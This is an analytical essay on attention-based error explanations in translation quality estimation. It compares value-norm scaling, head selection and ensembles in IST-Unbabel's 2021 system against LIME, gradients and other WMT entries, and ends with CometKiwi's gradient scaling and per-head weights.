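The quality estimation model that Treviso and colleagues explained builds its score from every position in the text. XLM-RoBERTa Large first processes the source and the translation together, and a learned weighted sum combines the vectors from all its layers into one vector per token. The model averages these vectors over the source to get $h_{\text{src}}$ and over the translation to get $h_{\text{hyp}}$. A small feed-forward network (FF) then turns the mean of the two into a quality score:

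$$\hat{y} = \text{FF}\big(0.5\,h_{\text{src}} + 0.5\,h_{\text{hyp}}\big)$$

I think this design suits attention-based explanations fairly well because averaging the columns of an attention matrix counts every attending token equally, and the final average also counts tokens in the same text equally. Averaging the columns this way would be hard to justify if the model computed its score from a single position.

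On the validation data, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.878 with human ratings for Romanian-English and 0.756 for Estonian-English.

Three of the nine explainers use attention weights: raw attention, cross-sentence attention and value-norm scaling. To score a translation token $j$, cross-sentence attention averages only over the set $S$ of source tokens:

$$a_j^{\text{cross}} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

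The method scores a source token by averaging over the translation tokens instead. In both cases, it ignores the attention a token gets from itself and from the rest of its own text. Treviso and colleagues tried this after noticing that some heads linked source words to plausible counterparts in the translation.

Two other explainers multiply gradients by vectors inside the model, one by the hidden states, which pass from layer to layer, and the other by the output of a layer's attention heads. Treviso and colleagues call the second "Gradient × Attention", but it doesn't use the attention weights directly. They also applied integrated gradients to the hidden states. The remaining three explainers were LIME, leave-one-out and a rationalizer.

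The table shows the results for Romanian-English, where recall is recall at top-K.

| Explainer | Source AUC | Translation AUC | Translation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-norm scaling | 0.785 | 0.814 | 0.634 |
| Cross-sentence attention | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.629 |
| Raw attention | 0.745 | 0.789 | 0.605 |
| Gradient × attention output | 0.710 | 0.762 | 0.563 |
| Gradient × hidden states | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.404 |
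| Integrated gradients | 0.654 | 0.656 | 0.385 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.697 | 0.592 | 0.357 |
| LIME | 0.647 | 0.589 | 0.330 |
| Rationalizer | 0.480 | 0.543 | 0.291 |

Scaled attention found errors slightly better than raw attention. It ranked an error word above a correct word in about 81 of every 100 pairs, compared with about 79 for raw attention. This improvement was much smaller than raw attention's improvement over LIME. All three attention methods did better than the other six, but each attention score comes from the best of 384 heads, while LIME and leave-one-out had only one version each.

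LIME and leave-one-out may have done badly at finding errors in the translation because removing an error doesn't repair it. If we mask "withdrawal" in the sentence about the Austrian retreat, the translation still lacks the right word, so the score from a good quality-estimation model shouldn't rise much. Masking the source word that the system mistranslated removes part of the mismatch, which would explain why both methods did better on the source.

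The comparison may also have been unfair to explainers whose scores can be negative. IST-Unbabel's released code has an option to take the absolute value of these scores before ranking the words, which would make a word that strongly raised the quality score look like an error. Treviso and colleagues don't state whether they used this option for the published results.

The validation labels are a further limitation because they come from post-edits, which, as Fomicheva and colleagues point out, don't always correspond to translation errors. The labels are the same for all nine methods, but they could still favour a method that tends to pick the kinds of words translators like to change.

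### Holding the head fixed

The top row of the table can combine explanations from two different heads, because Treviso and colleagues report the best head for the source and the best head for the translation separately. For the translation, layer 18 head 3 was best both with and without scaling, so the rise from 0.789 to 0.814 comes from scaling alone. For the source, the best raw result (0.745) came from layer 18 head 0, but the best scaled result (0.785) came from layer 19 head 2, so the difference of 0.04 combines the effects of scaling and changing heads.

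The appendix has the figures for a better comparison. This table gives the AUC for the same head under each method.

| Head | Language pair | Words ranked | Raw | Cross-sentence | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 head 3 | Romanian-English | translation | 0.789 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| Layer 18 head 3 | Romanian-English | source | 0.656 | 0.709 | 0.718 |
| Layer 18 head 3 | Estonian-English | translation | 0.709 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
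| Layer 18 head 3 | Estonian-English | source | 0.641 | 0.659 | 0.670 |
| Layer 19 head 2 | Romanian-English | translation | 0.69 | not reported | 0.810 |

The 0.69 in the last row comes from a heatmap of raw attention scores, not from the appendix. The heatmap lists each layer's heads from 15 down to 0. Its values for two heads in layer 18 match the appendix, which confirms this order.

Scaling therefore raised the AUC of layer 18 head 3 by between 0.016 and 0.062, and that of layer 19 head 2 by about 0.12. The published tables don't include the raw source result for layer 19 head 2, but it can't have been above 0.745, the highest of any raw head. Scaling must have raised it by at least 0.04, so the mixed comparison for the source, if anything, understates the effect of scaling on this head.

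The large gain for layer 19 head 2 is probably not typical. Treviso and colleagues listed the head because its scaled scores were among the best, and choosing heads this way favours those that scaling happened to help a lot. Before scaling, the head scored below the 0.73 that layer 19 reached when they averaged all its heads.

The source results may be the fairest test for layer 18 head 3, because the head was chosen for the tables by how well it found errors in the translation, with both raw and scaled weights, and not by how well it ranked source words. Scaling raised its source AUC by 0.062 for Romanian-English and 0.029 for Estonian-English. Average precision on the Romanian source rose from 0.457 to 0.569, a larger gain than in AUC.

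These comparisons cover only two heads, and Treviso and colleagues don't report confidence intervals or the average effect of scaling over all 384 heads. With about 1,000 sentences in each validation set, a difference of 0.016 in AUC could partly reflect which sentences the set contains, though it is reassuring that every same-head difference is in the same direction.

Cross-sentence attention weakens the case for norms. In layer 18 head 3, its gain was about 70% as large as the gain from scaling on the Romanian translations and 86% as large on the Romanian sources. On the Estonian translations, it beat scaling on all three metrics, but only by 0.001 to 0.003. Scaling had a clear advantage only on the Estonian sources, with a gain of 0.029 compared with 0.018 for cross-sentence attention.

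Value-norm scaling and cross-sentence attention may correct the same fault. If a head puts a lot of weight on the full stop, for example, scaling helps because the full stop has a short value vector. Cross-sentence attention would also help if that weight came mainly from tokens in the same text. Applying both corrections to the same head would test this. If their gains added up, they would be fixing different problems. If the combination did no better than either one alone, scaling would probably be only one of several ways to fix the same problem. Treviso and colleagues do not report this combination.

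Cross-sentence attention doesn't help every head. For layer 18 head 0, it raised the source AUC from 0.745 to 0.751 but lowered the translation AUC from 0.746 to 0.737.

### The official test

The team's submission to the 2021 competition used only scaled attention, so the official results measure how well that system found the words annotators had highlighted, but not how much scaling helped.

IST-Unbabel submitted an ensemble that averaged the scaled explanations from selected heads of several quality models. One of the models used RemBERT, another multilingual transformer, instead of XLM-RoBERTa. On the Romanian-English validation set, the ensemble raised the translation AUC from 0.814 to 0.842, about as much as scaling had added to raw attention.

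Among methods that used no word labels, its main competing method was Gringham, from Leiter (2021), *Reference-Free Word- and Sentence-Level Translation Evaluation with Token-Matching Metrics*. Gringham compares word vectors and gives a word in the translation a high error score if no word in the source has a similar vector. It uses no attention weights and does not start from a trained quality model.

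The overall winner was NICT-Kyoto, which Rubino, Fujita and Marie (2021) describe in *Error Identification for Machine Translation with Metric Embedding and Attention*. It entered the same track but was trained on automatically generated word labels. The table gives each system's translation AUC, then its recall at top-K.

| Language pair | LIME baseline | Gringham | IST-Unbabel | NICT-Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
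| Romanian-English | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.87 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.95 / 0.78 |
| Estonian-English | 0.62 / 0.43 | 0.84 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.90 / 0.73 |
| Russian-German | 0.40 / 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.75 / 0.47 | 0.93 / 0.74 |
| German-Chinese | 0.46 / 0.14 | 0.55 / 0.22 | 0.68 / 0.37 | 0.85 / 0.57 |

IST-Unbabel's system was far better than the LIME baseline in every language pair. The baseline explained a different quality model, so the gap is not due to the explainer alone. But LIME also did badly when Treviso and colleagues applied it to their own model.

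The German-Chinese figures for IST-Unbabel are uncertain. The team also entered a second system, trained on word labels, and the organizers' report and the paper by Treviso and colleagues swap the two systems' German-Chinese results. The table uses the organizers' figures. Treviso and colleagues report a translation AUC of 0.707 and a recall of 0.336 for the scaled-attention ensemble. They claim that the ensemble, which doesn't use word labels, has a higher AUC than the second system, but this holds only with their figures. The ensemble beats Gringham by a wide margin with either set.

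Gringham's results weaken the case that scaled attention is uniquely good at detecting errors. Gringham had a higher AUC than IST-Unbabel in Estonian-English and Russian-German, including 0.84 to 0.77 on the Russian source sentences. IST-Unbabel usually had better recall, so its highest-ranked words were more often real errors. But a system can evidently find many translation errors by looking for words whose vectors have no close match in the other language, and an attention-based explainer might be detecting the same mismatch.

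NICT-Kyoto's success is poor evidence for attention as an explanation, even though it uses an attention mechanism. Fomicheva and colleagues note that the two systems using attention weights had the best results in the constrained track. However, Rubino and colleagues had first trained NICT-Kyoto on tens of millions of machine-translated sentences with generated word labels and sentence scores. Without this step, its translation AUC on the validation sets dropped from about 0.94 to 0.57 for Romanian-English and from about 0.90 to 0.63 for Estonian-English.

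Part of that collapse was probably inevitable, because the layers that turn the system's attention weights into word scores have their own parameters, and without the generated labels they could not learn what an error looks like. The experiment shows how much the system relied on its synthetic data. It also means that IST-Unbabel's is the only strong attention-based result that did not depend on word labels for training.

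The ensemble also matched highlighted words better than post-edits. Its translation AUC was higher on the test set, which used highlighted words, than on the validation set, which used post-edits: 0.881 versus 0.842 for Romanian-English and 0.824 versus 0.764 for Estonian-English. The two sets contain different sentences, so the labels may not fully explain the difference. But a quality model's attention could plausibly match serious errors more closely than it matches a translator's stylistic changes.

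### A second comparison, without norms

Attention did less well against gradients in another study of the same task. In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2022) used the smaller XLM-RoBERTa Base and a quality model that computes its score from a single special token. They averaged the raw attention weights over all the heads in a layer instead of picking one head, and they didn't test norms.

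They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and the information bottleneck. The information bottleneck adds as much noise as it can to the vectors inside the model without spoiling the prediction, and gives high scores to words where it can add only a little. The table covers translations that people had rated below 70 out of 100, with labels from post-editing. The last three columns show how often the highest-scored word was an error.

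| Explainer | AUC, Romanian | AUC, Estonian | AUC, Nepali | Top word, Romanian | Top word, Estonian | Top word, Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 80% | 52% | 88% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 84% | 72% | 91% |
| Information bottleneck | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 71% | 56% | 80% |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 40% | 65% | 76% |
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 36% | 38% | 62% |

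All the translations were into English. Attention had the higher AUC in two of the three language pairs, but integrated gradients ranked an error first more often in all three, so they would have been better for a translator who wanted to check only one word per sentence. For Estonian, they ranked an error first more often by 20 percentage points.

The ranking also depended on what the quality model was trained to predict. When Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras trained it to predict the amount of post-editing rather than a quality rating, attention had the higher AUC for Estonian too (0.69 compared with 0.66).

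The poor result for LIME and the good one for raw attention on Romanian agree with Treviso and colleagues' findings. However, attention had a large advantage over integrated gradients in their Estonian results, where the best raw head reached a translation AUC of 0.709 and integrated gradients reached 0.571. Here the two are level. The studies differ in model size, how the model computes its score, and how they combine heads, so it isn't possible to say which difference matters most.

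Even the better methods did much worse than a model trained on word labels, which reached an AUC of 0.88 for Romanian, 0.84 for Estonian and 0.82 for Nepali. The better methods did about as well as a method that needs access to the translation system but no word labels. That method treats a word as a likely error if the system produced it with low probability.

### Why scaling might help

Scaling may help simply because it ranks rare words above punctuation and common words, which have short value vectors in BERT and may have them in XLM-RoBERTa too. There is some evidence that quality models associate rare words with errors. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras checked how often the highest-scored words occurred in the translation system's training data. These words tended to be rare in sentences to which the quality model gave low scores and common in sentences to which it gave high scores. (This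 follows their text; the caption of their figure labels the two lines the other way round.) Rare words are often harder to translate, so the association may reflect real errors.

The value vectors may also contain information about the errors themselves. By layer 18, the vector at a word's position contains a lot of context and could indicate that the word doesn't fit the source. A head whose value matrix stretches vectors in the direction that indicates this mismatch would give mistranslated words longer value vectors. "Bank" might then have a longer value vector where it is the wrong translation than where it is right, which frequency alone could not explain.

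This idea fits what Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras found in their own model. Errors scored higher than other words in the later layers, and the rankings from integrated gradients were most accurate in layers 9 to 11 of 12. They had expected explanations based on the input layer to fail, because a word's input vector contains no information about the source sentence. Leiter's results also suggest that the vectors contain enough information to find many errors without attention weights.

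Scaling was originally justified as a better measure of a token's contribution to the head's output than the weight alone. If the quality model relies on errors to produce its score, a better measure of contributions should find more of those errors. Of the three explanations, only this one would make the gain a direct sign that scaling better shows what the head does.

For layer 18 head 3, scaling helped most on the Romanian source, where the raw AUC was only 0.656. Treviso and colleagues observed that heads good at finding errors in the translation usually attend to translation tokens. The small weights such a head gives to source words may be mostly noise. If so, the norms supplied much of the useful information there. This explanation is uncertain, because raw attention was just as weak on the Estonian source but the gain was half as large.

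Measuring how well the norms find errors without the attention weights would help to separate these explanations. The metrics depend only on the order of the words, and a scaled score $s_j = a_j\|v_j\|$ puts words in the same order as its logarithm:

$$\log s_j = \log a_j + \log \|v_j\|$$

Scaling therefore adds a second score to $\log a_j$. When the sum does better than $\log a_j$ alone, we can't tell how much of its success comes from the second score until we also test that score alone.

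The invented five-token example shows that the usual comparison can mislead. Scaling raised the AUC of raw attention from 0.50 to 0.83, but ranking the tokens by norm alone also gives 0.83, so the attention weights add nothing to the accuracy of the scaled explanation in this example. Ranked by norm, "withdrawal" (6) comes first, followed by "pursuing" (3.5), "Austria" (3), "troops" (2) and the full stop (0.4). "Withdrawal" outranks all three correct tokens and "Austria" outranks two of them, which gives an AUC of 5/6.

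Treviso and colleagues' tables don't include results for norms without attention. *The Inside Story* (2023), a later comparison of explainers, doesn't report them either. Its four methods include raw attention and attention scaled by gradients, but none uses the value norm.

If norms alone reached about 0.80 for layer 19 head 2, the result would not be a success for attention. If they reached only 0.55, the result would depend on combining norms with attention. A second test could separate the effect of word frequency from information about errors by replacing each norm with the same word's average norm over many sentences. Scaling by these averages would keep the advantage for rare words but remove anything specific to the sentence, so any gain that disappeared would have come from how the model represented that word in that translation.

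## What does choosing heads by detection score add, and what does it cost?

Choosing the best attention head instead of averaging its whole layer raised raw attention's AUC on Romanian-English translations from 0.74 to 0.79. That gain is about twice what value-norm scaling then added to the same head. But choosing the head requires sentences with word-level error labels, and when there are few of them, the chosen head's score is partly luck.

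### From 384 heads to one explanation

Treviso and colleagues trained their quality model only on sentence scores, then used labelled validation sentences to search its heads. The search works as follows:

1. Run the trained model on sentence pairs with at least one labelled error, and save every head's attention matrix.
2. Turn each matrix into word scores by averaging its columns, multiplying by the value norms if desired, and adding up the scores of word pieces.
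3. Calculate each head's AUC on each sentence and average over the sentences.
4. Rank the heads, once for source words and once for translation words, and keep the best.
5. Average the word scores of the chosen heads, which can come from different models.

If $s_n^{(h)}$ is head $h$'s list of word scores for sentence $n$, and $z_n$ is the list of labels, the head's detection score over $N$ sentences is

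$$D(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{AUC}\big(s_n^{(h)}, z_n\big)$$

The search uses the labels only to choose which of the model's many attention matrices to show people. It does not change the quality model or its predictions.

### Where the useful heads are

Treviso and colleagues published a heatmap with the AUC of all 384 heads of XLM-RoBERTa Large on Romanian-English translations, using raw attention. Most heads are close to chance: 300 of them score between 0.40 and 0.60. All 21 heads that reach 0.70 are in three neighbouring layers. (The heatmap numbers the layers from 0 to 23.)

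| Layers | Heads at 0.70 or above | Best single head | Best layer average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0 of 272 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 17 | 3 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 10 of 16 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 19 | 8 of 16 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 20–23 | 0 of 64 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Someone without labels might well have chosen the last layer, since it is closest to the output. Its averaged attention scores only 0.52.

The choice of layer therefore matters more than the choice of head within it. The 16 heads in layer 18 have a mean AUC of 0.69 when scored separately. Averaging their attention weights before scoring gives 0.74, and only four of the heads do better than that. Even in this layer, one head scores 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

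Averaging several heads' scores can detect errors better than most of those heads do individually, because heads make different mistakes. Suppose one head gives an error word a score of 0.4 and two correct words 0.5 and 0.1, while another head gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Each head ranks a correct word first, but the averages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which puts the error first. Averaging all 384 heads is less promising because most of them carry little information about errors.

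### Why heads differ

Researchers already knew that heads specialize. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They found that some heads nearly always attended to a neighbouring word and others followed grammatical relations. In an English-Russian model, the best head for linking objects to their verbs was right 73% of the time, compared with 41% for a rule that always guesses the most common distance between the two.

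They also found a head in the first layer that attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it gave its largest weight to the rarest word in 66% of sentences, excluding those made up entirely of very common words. If rare words are often mistranslated, a search for heads that detect errors could select such a head even if it never compared the translation with its source. No first-layer head in the quality model scores above 0.61, so a rare-word head in that layer could not explain the result, though a later head might also favour rare words.

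Voita and colleagues tested which heads mattered by giving each one a gate that could switch it off and penalizing every open gate while they continued to train the encoder. They could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads from the English-Russian model, which lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. The heads with clear positional or grammatical roles tended to be removed last.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical study, suggests why including the other heads can make an average worse. In its simplified attention model, heads that don't focus on the relevant token must put their weight on irrelevant ones, which makes the attention maps noisy. This model can be pruned to about one head per hidden feature without much loss.

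These results make it reasonable to look for a few informative heads. But Voita and colleagues' pruning kept the heads that the model needed for its own task, while a head scores well on detection when its attention matches human labels, whether or not the model needs it. Heads also may not have fixed roles. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that a head's effect can depend on the context and on its interactions with other heads.

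### Different heads for different words and languages

The best head for finding translation errors may be a poor choice for finding the source words that caused them. This table shows the AUC of the heads that Treviso and colleagues' search selected in XLM-RoBERTa Large.

| Head | Romanian source | Romanian translation | Estonian source | Estonian translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 head 3, raw | 0.656 | 0.789 | 0.641 | 0.709 |
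| Layer 18 head 0, raw | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.666 | 0.706 |
| Layer 18 head 3, scaled | 0.718 | 0.814 | 0.670 | 0.726 |
| Layer 19 head 2, scaled | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.733 | 0.740 |

With raw attention, using head 3 for both the source and the translation would lower the Romanian source AUC by 0.089 compared with head 0. Treviso and colleagues noticed that heads that did well on the source usually attended across the two texts, unlike those that did well on the translation. After scaling by value norms, layer 19 head 2 does well on both, so one head would nearly be enough.

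The chosen heads carry over well between the two language pairs. With raw attention, the search picks the same two heads for Estonian as for Romanian. With scaling, it picks layer 18 head 3 for Romanian translations and layer 19 head 2 for Estonian ones. The head chosen with Romanian labels would get an AUC of 0.726 on Estonian translations, compared with 0.740 for the head chosen with Estonian labels. In the opposite direction, the loss would be only 0.004.

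This is a fairly easy test, since both pairs translate into English and use the same quality model. Changing the model is riskier. Treviso and colleagues also used a version of XLM-RoBERTa Large first trained on human ratings of news translations in 30 language pairs. Its best heads were in layer 23 for Romanian and layer 21 for Estonian. For their third model, RemBERT, the best explanation for translation words in both language pairs is listed as layer 23, with no head number. This was presumably the average of the whole layer, in which case none of the model's 576 heads was better on its own.

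### Averaging across models

Finally, the team averaged the scaled explanations of several chosen heads. The three-part average in the table combines the two XLM-RoBERTa heads above with RemBERT's layer 23. The four-part average adds a head from the model trained on news translations.

| Explanation | Romanian source | Romanian translation | Estonian source | Estonian translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
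| Best single | 0.785 | 0.814 | 0.750 | 0.740 |
| Average of three | 0.804 | 0.840 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| Average of four | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.744 | 0.764 |

On the Romanian translations, nearly all of the 0.028 gain in AUC came from the first three explanations. On the Estonian source, both averages had a slightly lower AUC than the best single RemBERT head. Treviso and colleagues conclude that averaging gives the best results on every metric and language pair, but their tables support this only for translation words.

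We can't tell from these results how much of the gain comes from using different models, because there is no score for the two XLM-RoBERTa heads averaged without RemBERT. A plain average also gives more influence to explanations whose scores are more spread out, and value norms can differ in scale between models.

Averaging poor explanations doesn't improve them much. Fomicheva and colleagues describe a competing team, HeyTUDa, that combined six explainers, including LIME and integrated gradients, without using labels to weight them. The combination had an AUC of 0.68 on the Romanian-English test translations, compared with 0.63 for the LIME baseline and 0.88 for Treviso and colleagues' average of selected heads.

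### The labels behind a label-free method

The 2021 competition classed this system among those that used no word-level supervision. The model was trained without word labels, but they were used to choose which heads supplied the explanation. They also informed the decisions to use scaling and to add up the scores of word pieces. Explaining a sentence score was attractive partly because nobody would need to label individual words, but head selection requires some of that labelling.

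In his doctoral thesis, *Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation*, Treviso (2023) calls the manual search over heads a "significant weakness" of the approach. The search needs labels only for the validation set, about 1,000 sentences per language pair, while ordinary supervised training uses 7,000. But the same XLM-RoBERTa model reached a translation AUC of 0.928 on Romanian-English when it trained on word labels, compared with 0.814 for its best scaled head. Anyone with 1,000 labelled sentences could also train a small error classifier on the quality model's vectors, and Treviso and colleagues don't report whether that would beat choosing a head.

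Without labels, there is no obvious way to choose heads. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) faced a similar problem in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, where they tried to predict translation quality from the translation system's own attention. They measured how spread out each head's attention was, but it wasn't clear which heads and layers would be most informative, so they used either the lowest value from any head or the mean over all heads.

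Treviso's thesis shows how much labels help in a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa Base, which has 144 heads. These are the overall AUCs for six language pairs. The gradient norm scores each word by the length of its gradient.

| Explanation | Uses word labels | Source AUC | Translation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | no | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Attention, all heads | no | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gradient norm | no | 0.67 | 0.59 |
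| Attention, best layer | yes | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Attention, best head | yes | 0.67 | 0.66 |

On translation words, attention beats the gradient norm only when labels are used to choose a head; without labels, the two perform equally well. On source words, even the best head only matches the gradient norm, which needs no labels. So in this model, attention's advantage over gradients comes from selection. Choosing a layer gives most of the benefit, as in the 2021 heatmap, and on Romanian-English translations the best layer slightly outscored the best head, 0.76 to 0.75.

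### How much of the winner's score is luck?

The best of 384 heads would look better than average even if all the heads were equally good. Suppose that a head's AUC varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Its average over $N$ sentences then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The highest of 384 independent, normally distributed values is on average about three standard deviations above their mean, so the winner's expected advantage from luck is

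$$\text{expected gain} \approx \frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A value of 0.25 for $\sigma$ is realistic. For a 20-word translation, the AUC of a random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.22 if two words are errors and 0.30 if one is. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, the winner would gain about 0.17 on 20 sentences, 0.03 on 500 and 0.02 on 1,000.

The true gain is probably smaller, because heads in the same model are not independent and a head whose true AUC is at chance almost certainly won't beat one whose true AUC is 0.79. Luck can therefore explain only a small part of the best head's score for Romanian-English.

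With 100 labelled sentences, each head's average AUC would have a standard deviation of 0.025, so a head with a true AUC of 0.76 could easily score higher than one with 0.79. Choosing the wrong head would do little harm to someone who only wanted highlights. Reporting the chosen head's score on those same 100 sentences would be more misleading, because chance could raise it by up to about 0.075.

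The Russian-German results may show the effect of fitting the choice of heads to a small sample. The competition supplied only 20 labelled sentences for this pair, and the averaged explanations had a translation AUC of 0.855 on them. On the official test set, which had 1,061 translations with errors, the AUC was 0.755. We'd expect a fall like this if the choice had been fitted to the 20 sentences, but it could also have happened because the test sentences were different or because the first score was noisy. An average over 20 sentences has a standard deviation of about 0.056 even without any selection of heads, and Treviso and colleagues warn that results on such a small sample are noisy. They also checked explanations on English-German data to make their evaluation more reliable, which should have limited the influence of the 20 sentences.

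The solution is to choose heads on some sentences and measure their performance on others. In the experiments for the following year's competition, the team split each development set into two halves of about 500 sentences, one for choosing and one for testing. Using fewer sentences makes the choice slightly less reliable, but the score on the second half is no longer inflated by heads that happened to do well on the sentences used to choose them.

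### What would be a fair comparison with LIME?

In Treviso and colleagues' comparison of explainers, attention's best score was chosen from 384 heads and the gradient methods' best scores from about 25 layers, while LIME had only one score. The best gradient results came from layers 15 and 17. On Romanian-English translations, LIME's AUC was 0.589. Only about a quarter of the individual heads in the heatmap scored higher, so a head picked at random would usually have done worse than LIME.

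One fair test would compare LIME with attention averaged over all heads, or with a head chosen by a rule fixed in advance, so that neither method uses labels. Treviso and colleagues don't report the average over all 384 heads.

A second test would let both methods use the same labels. Researchers could tune LIME's settings, such as the number of altered sentences it creates and whether it deletes or masks words, on the same validation sentences they use to choose a head. They could then evaluate both methods on new sentences. To match the number of options exactly, they could try 384 combinations of settings. These would probably differ from one another much less than the heads do, so LIME might gain little from the tuning, which would give attention an advantage for anyone who has labels.

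The published results already allow a partial fair test. If we choose layer 18 head 3 using only the Romanian labels, its AUC on Estonian translations is 0.709 with raw attention and 0.726 with scaling. Luck in the selection can't have inflated these figures, because the choice used no Estonian labels. On the same translations, LIME scored 0.541 and the best gradient method scored 0.689, even though the gradient method's layer was chosen with Estonian labels. Attention therefore still outperforms LIME, at least for a second language pair translated into English by a similar system, but its lead over gradients becomes quite small.

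## Do gradients and learned head weights improve the method?

Gradients and learned head weights only slightly improved error detection in CometKiwi, the system that introduced both to this task. Averaging the five best heads instead of using one helped much more.

Rei and colleagues, from the team behind the 2021 system, entered CometKiwi in the 2022 WMT competition. They started from value-norm scaling and the search for the best heads on labelled validation sentences. They built quality models on two pretrained Transformers, RemBERT and InfoXLM Large, the latter of which has as many layers and heads as XLM-RoBERTa Large. The new models compute the quality score from the vector of a special token at the start of the text, whereas the 2021 model averaged over all positions.

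### Scaling by a gradient

The first change replaces the norm of the value vector with the norm of a gradient. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted quality score and $a_j$ is token $j$'s averaged attention weight, the new score is

$$s_j = a_j \left\| \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial v_j} \right\|$$

Unlike the value norm, this gradient depends on the predicted score.

The gradient also contains the attention weights already. For each attending token $i$, the head forms the sum $z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, and $v_j$ can affect the prediction only through these sums. By the chain rule,

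$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial z_i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_j = a_j \left\| \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, \delta_i \right\|$$

The weights therefore enter the score twice, once in $a_j$ and once inside the gradient. If every attending token affected the prediction in the same way, all the $\delta_i$ would equal the same vector $\delta$, and the score would be $n a_j^2 \|\delta\|$. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so the ranking would be the same as with raw attention. The gradient can change the ranking only when the attending tokens' effects on the prediction differ in size or direction.

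In CometKiwi's last layer, only the special token's sum can affect the model's score, so $s_j$ is proportional to $a_j$ times the weight that the special token gives to token $j$. Suppose a full stop has an average weight of 0.40 but gets only 0.05 from the special token, while "withdrawal" averages 0.12 but gets 0.30. Their $s_j$ values are then proportional to 0.020 and 0.036, so "withdrawal" ranks first. The gradient therefore partly corrects for averaging equally over attending tokens, an approach that suits this model less well than the 2021 one.

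The gradient norm does not correct the problem that value norms were meant to solve. The formula for the gradient with respect to $v_j$ does not include the length of $v_j$, so a separator token with a large attention weight and a very short value vector can still get a high score. Like the value norm, the gradient norm has no sign.

### Where the idea came from

Rei and colleagues drew on findings by Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, but the two formulas differ. Chrysostomou and Aletras multiply each attention weight by the gradient with respect to *that weight*, a method they credit to Serrano and Smith. For an attention head, adding this product over all the attending tokens gives

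$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, (v_j \cdot \delta_i) = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial v_j}$$

This is gradient × input applied to the value vector. It includes the weights once, along with the vector's length and direction, and keeps the sign. CometKiwi's version leaves out the value vector and includes the weights a second time. Rei and colleagues don't report a test of the original version on translations.

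Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT models to classify the sentiment of reviews and compared five explainers. One of their two measures, normalized comprehensiveness, masks the top-ranked words $\mathcal{R}$ and divides the resulting fall in the predicted class's probability by the fall from blanking the whole input:

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x_{\setminus \mathcal{R}})\big)}{\max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid 0)\big)}$$

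Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. If masking lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and blanking everything lowers it to 0.5, the result is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The table averages the results of masking the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

| Reviews | Random | Raw attention | Attention × its gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, single sentences | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
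| Films, full reviews | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Digital music | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Pantry products | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Musical instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Attention scaled by its gradient came first on all six datasets. It also came first whenever Chrysostomou and Aletras tested a model on reviews from a dataset it wasn't trained on, and on their other measure, which keeps only the top-ranked words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Raw attention was no better than random on reviews of musical instruments. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) followed the same set-up and found that gradient-scaled attention and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value, did better than the other explanation methods.

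*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) also compares attention scaled by input norms, which is close to value-norm scaling. For attention models other than transformers, average comprehensiveness was 0.248 with raw attention, 0.257 with input norms and 0.359 with gradients. Gradients therefore seem to improve attention much more than norms do on this test of faithfulness, which measures changes in the model's prediction. The result doesn't show that gradients would also match human error marks better.

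### Learning a weight for each head

CometKiwi's second change, Head Mix, alters the quality model itself. Like the 2021 model, the standard version gives each layer a learned weight. Head Mix also gives each head a weight within its layer:

$$H_{\text{mix}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \beta_\ell \sum_{h} \gamma_{\ell,h}\, h_{\ell,h}$$

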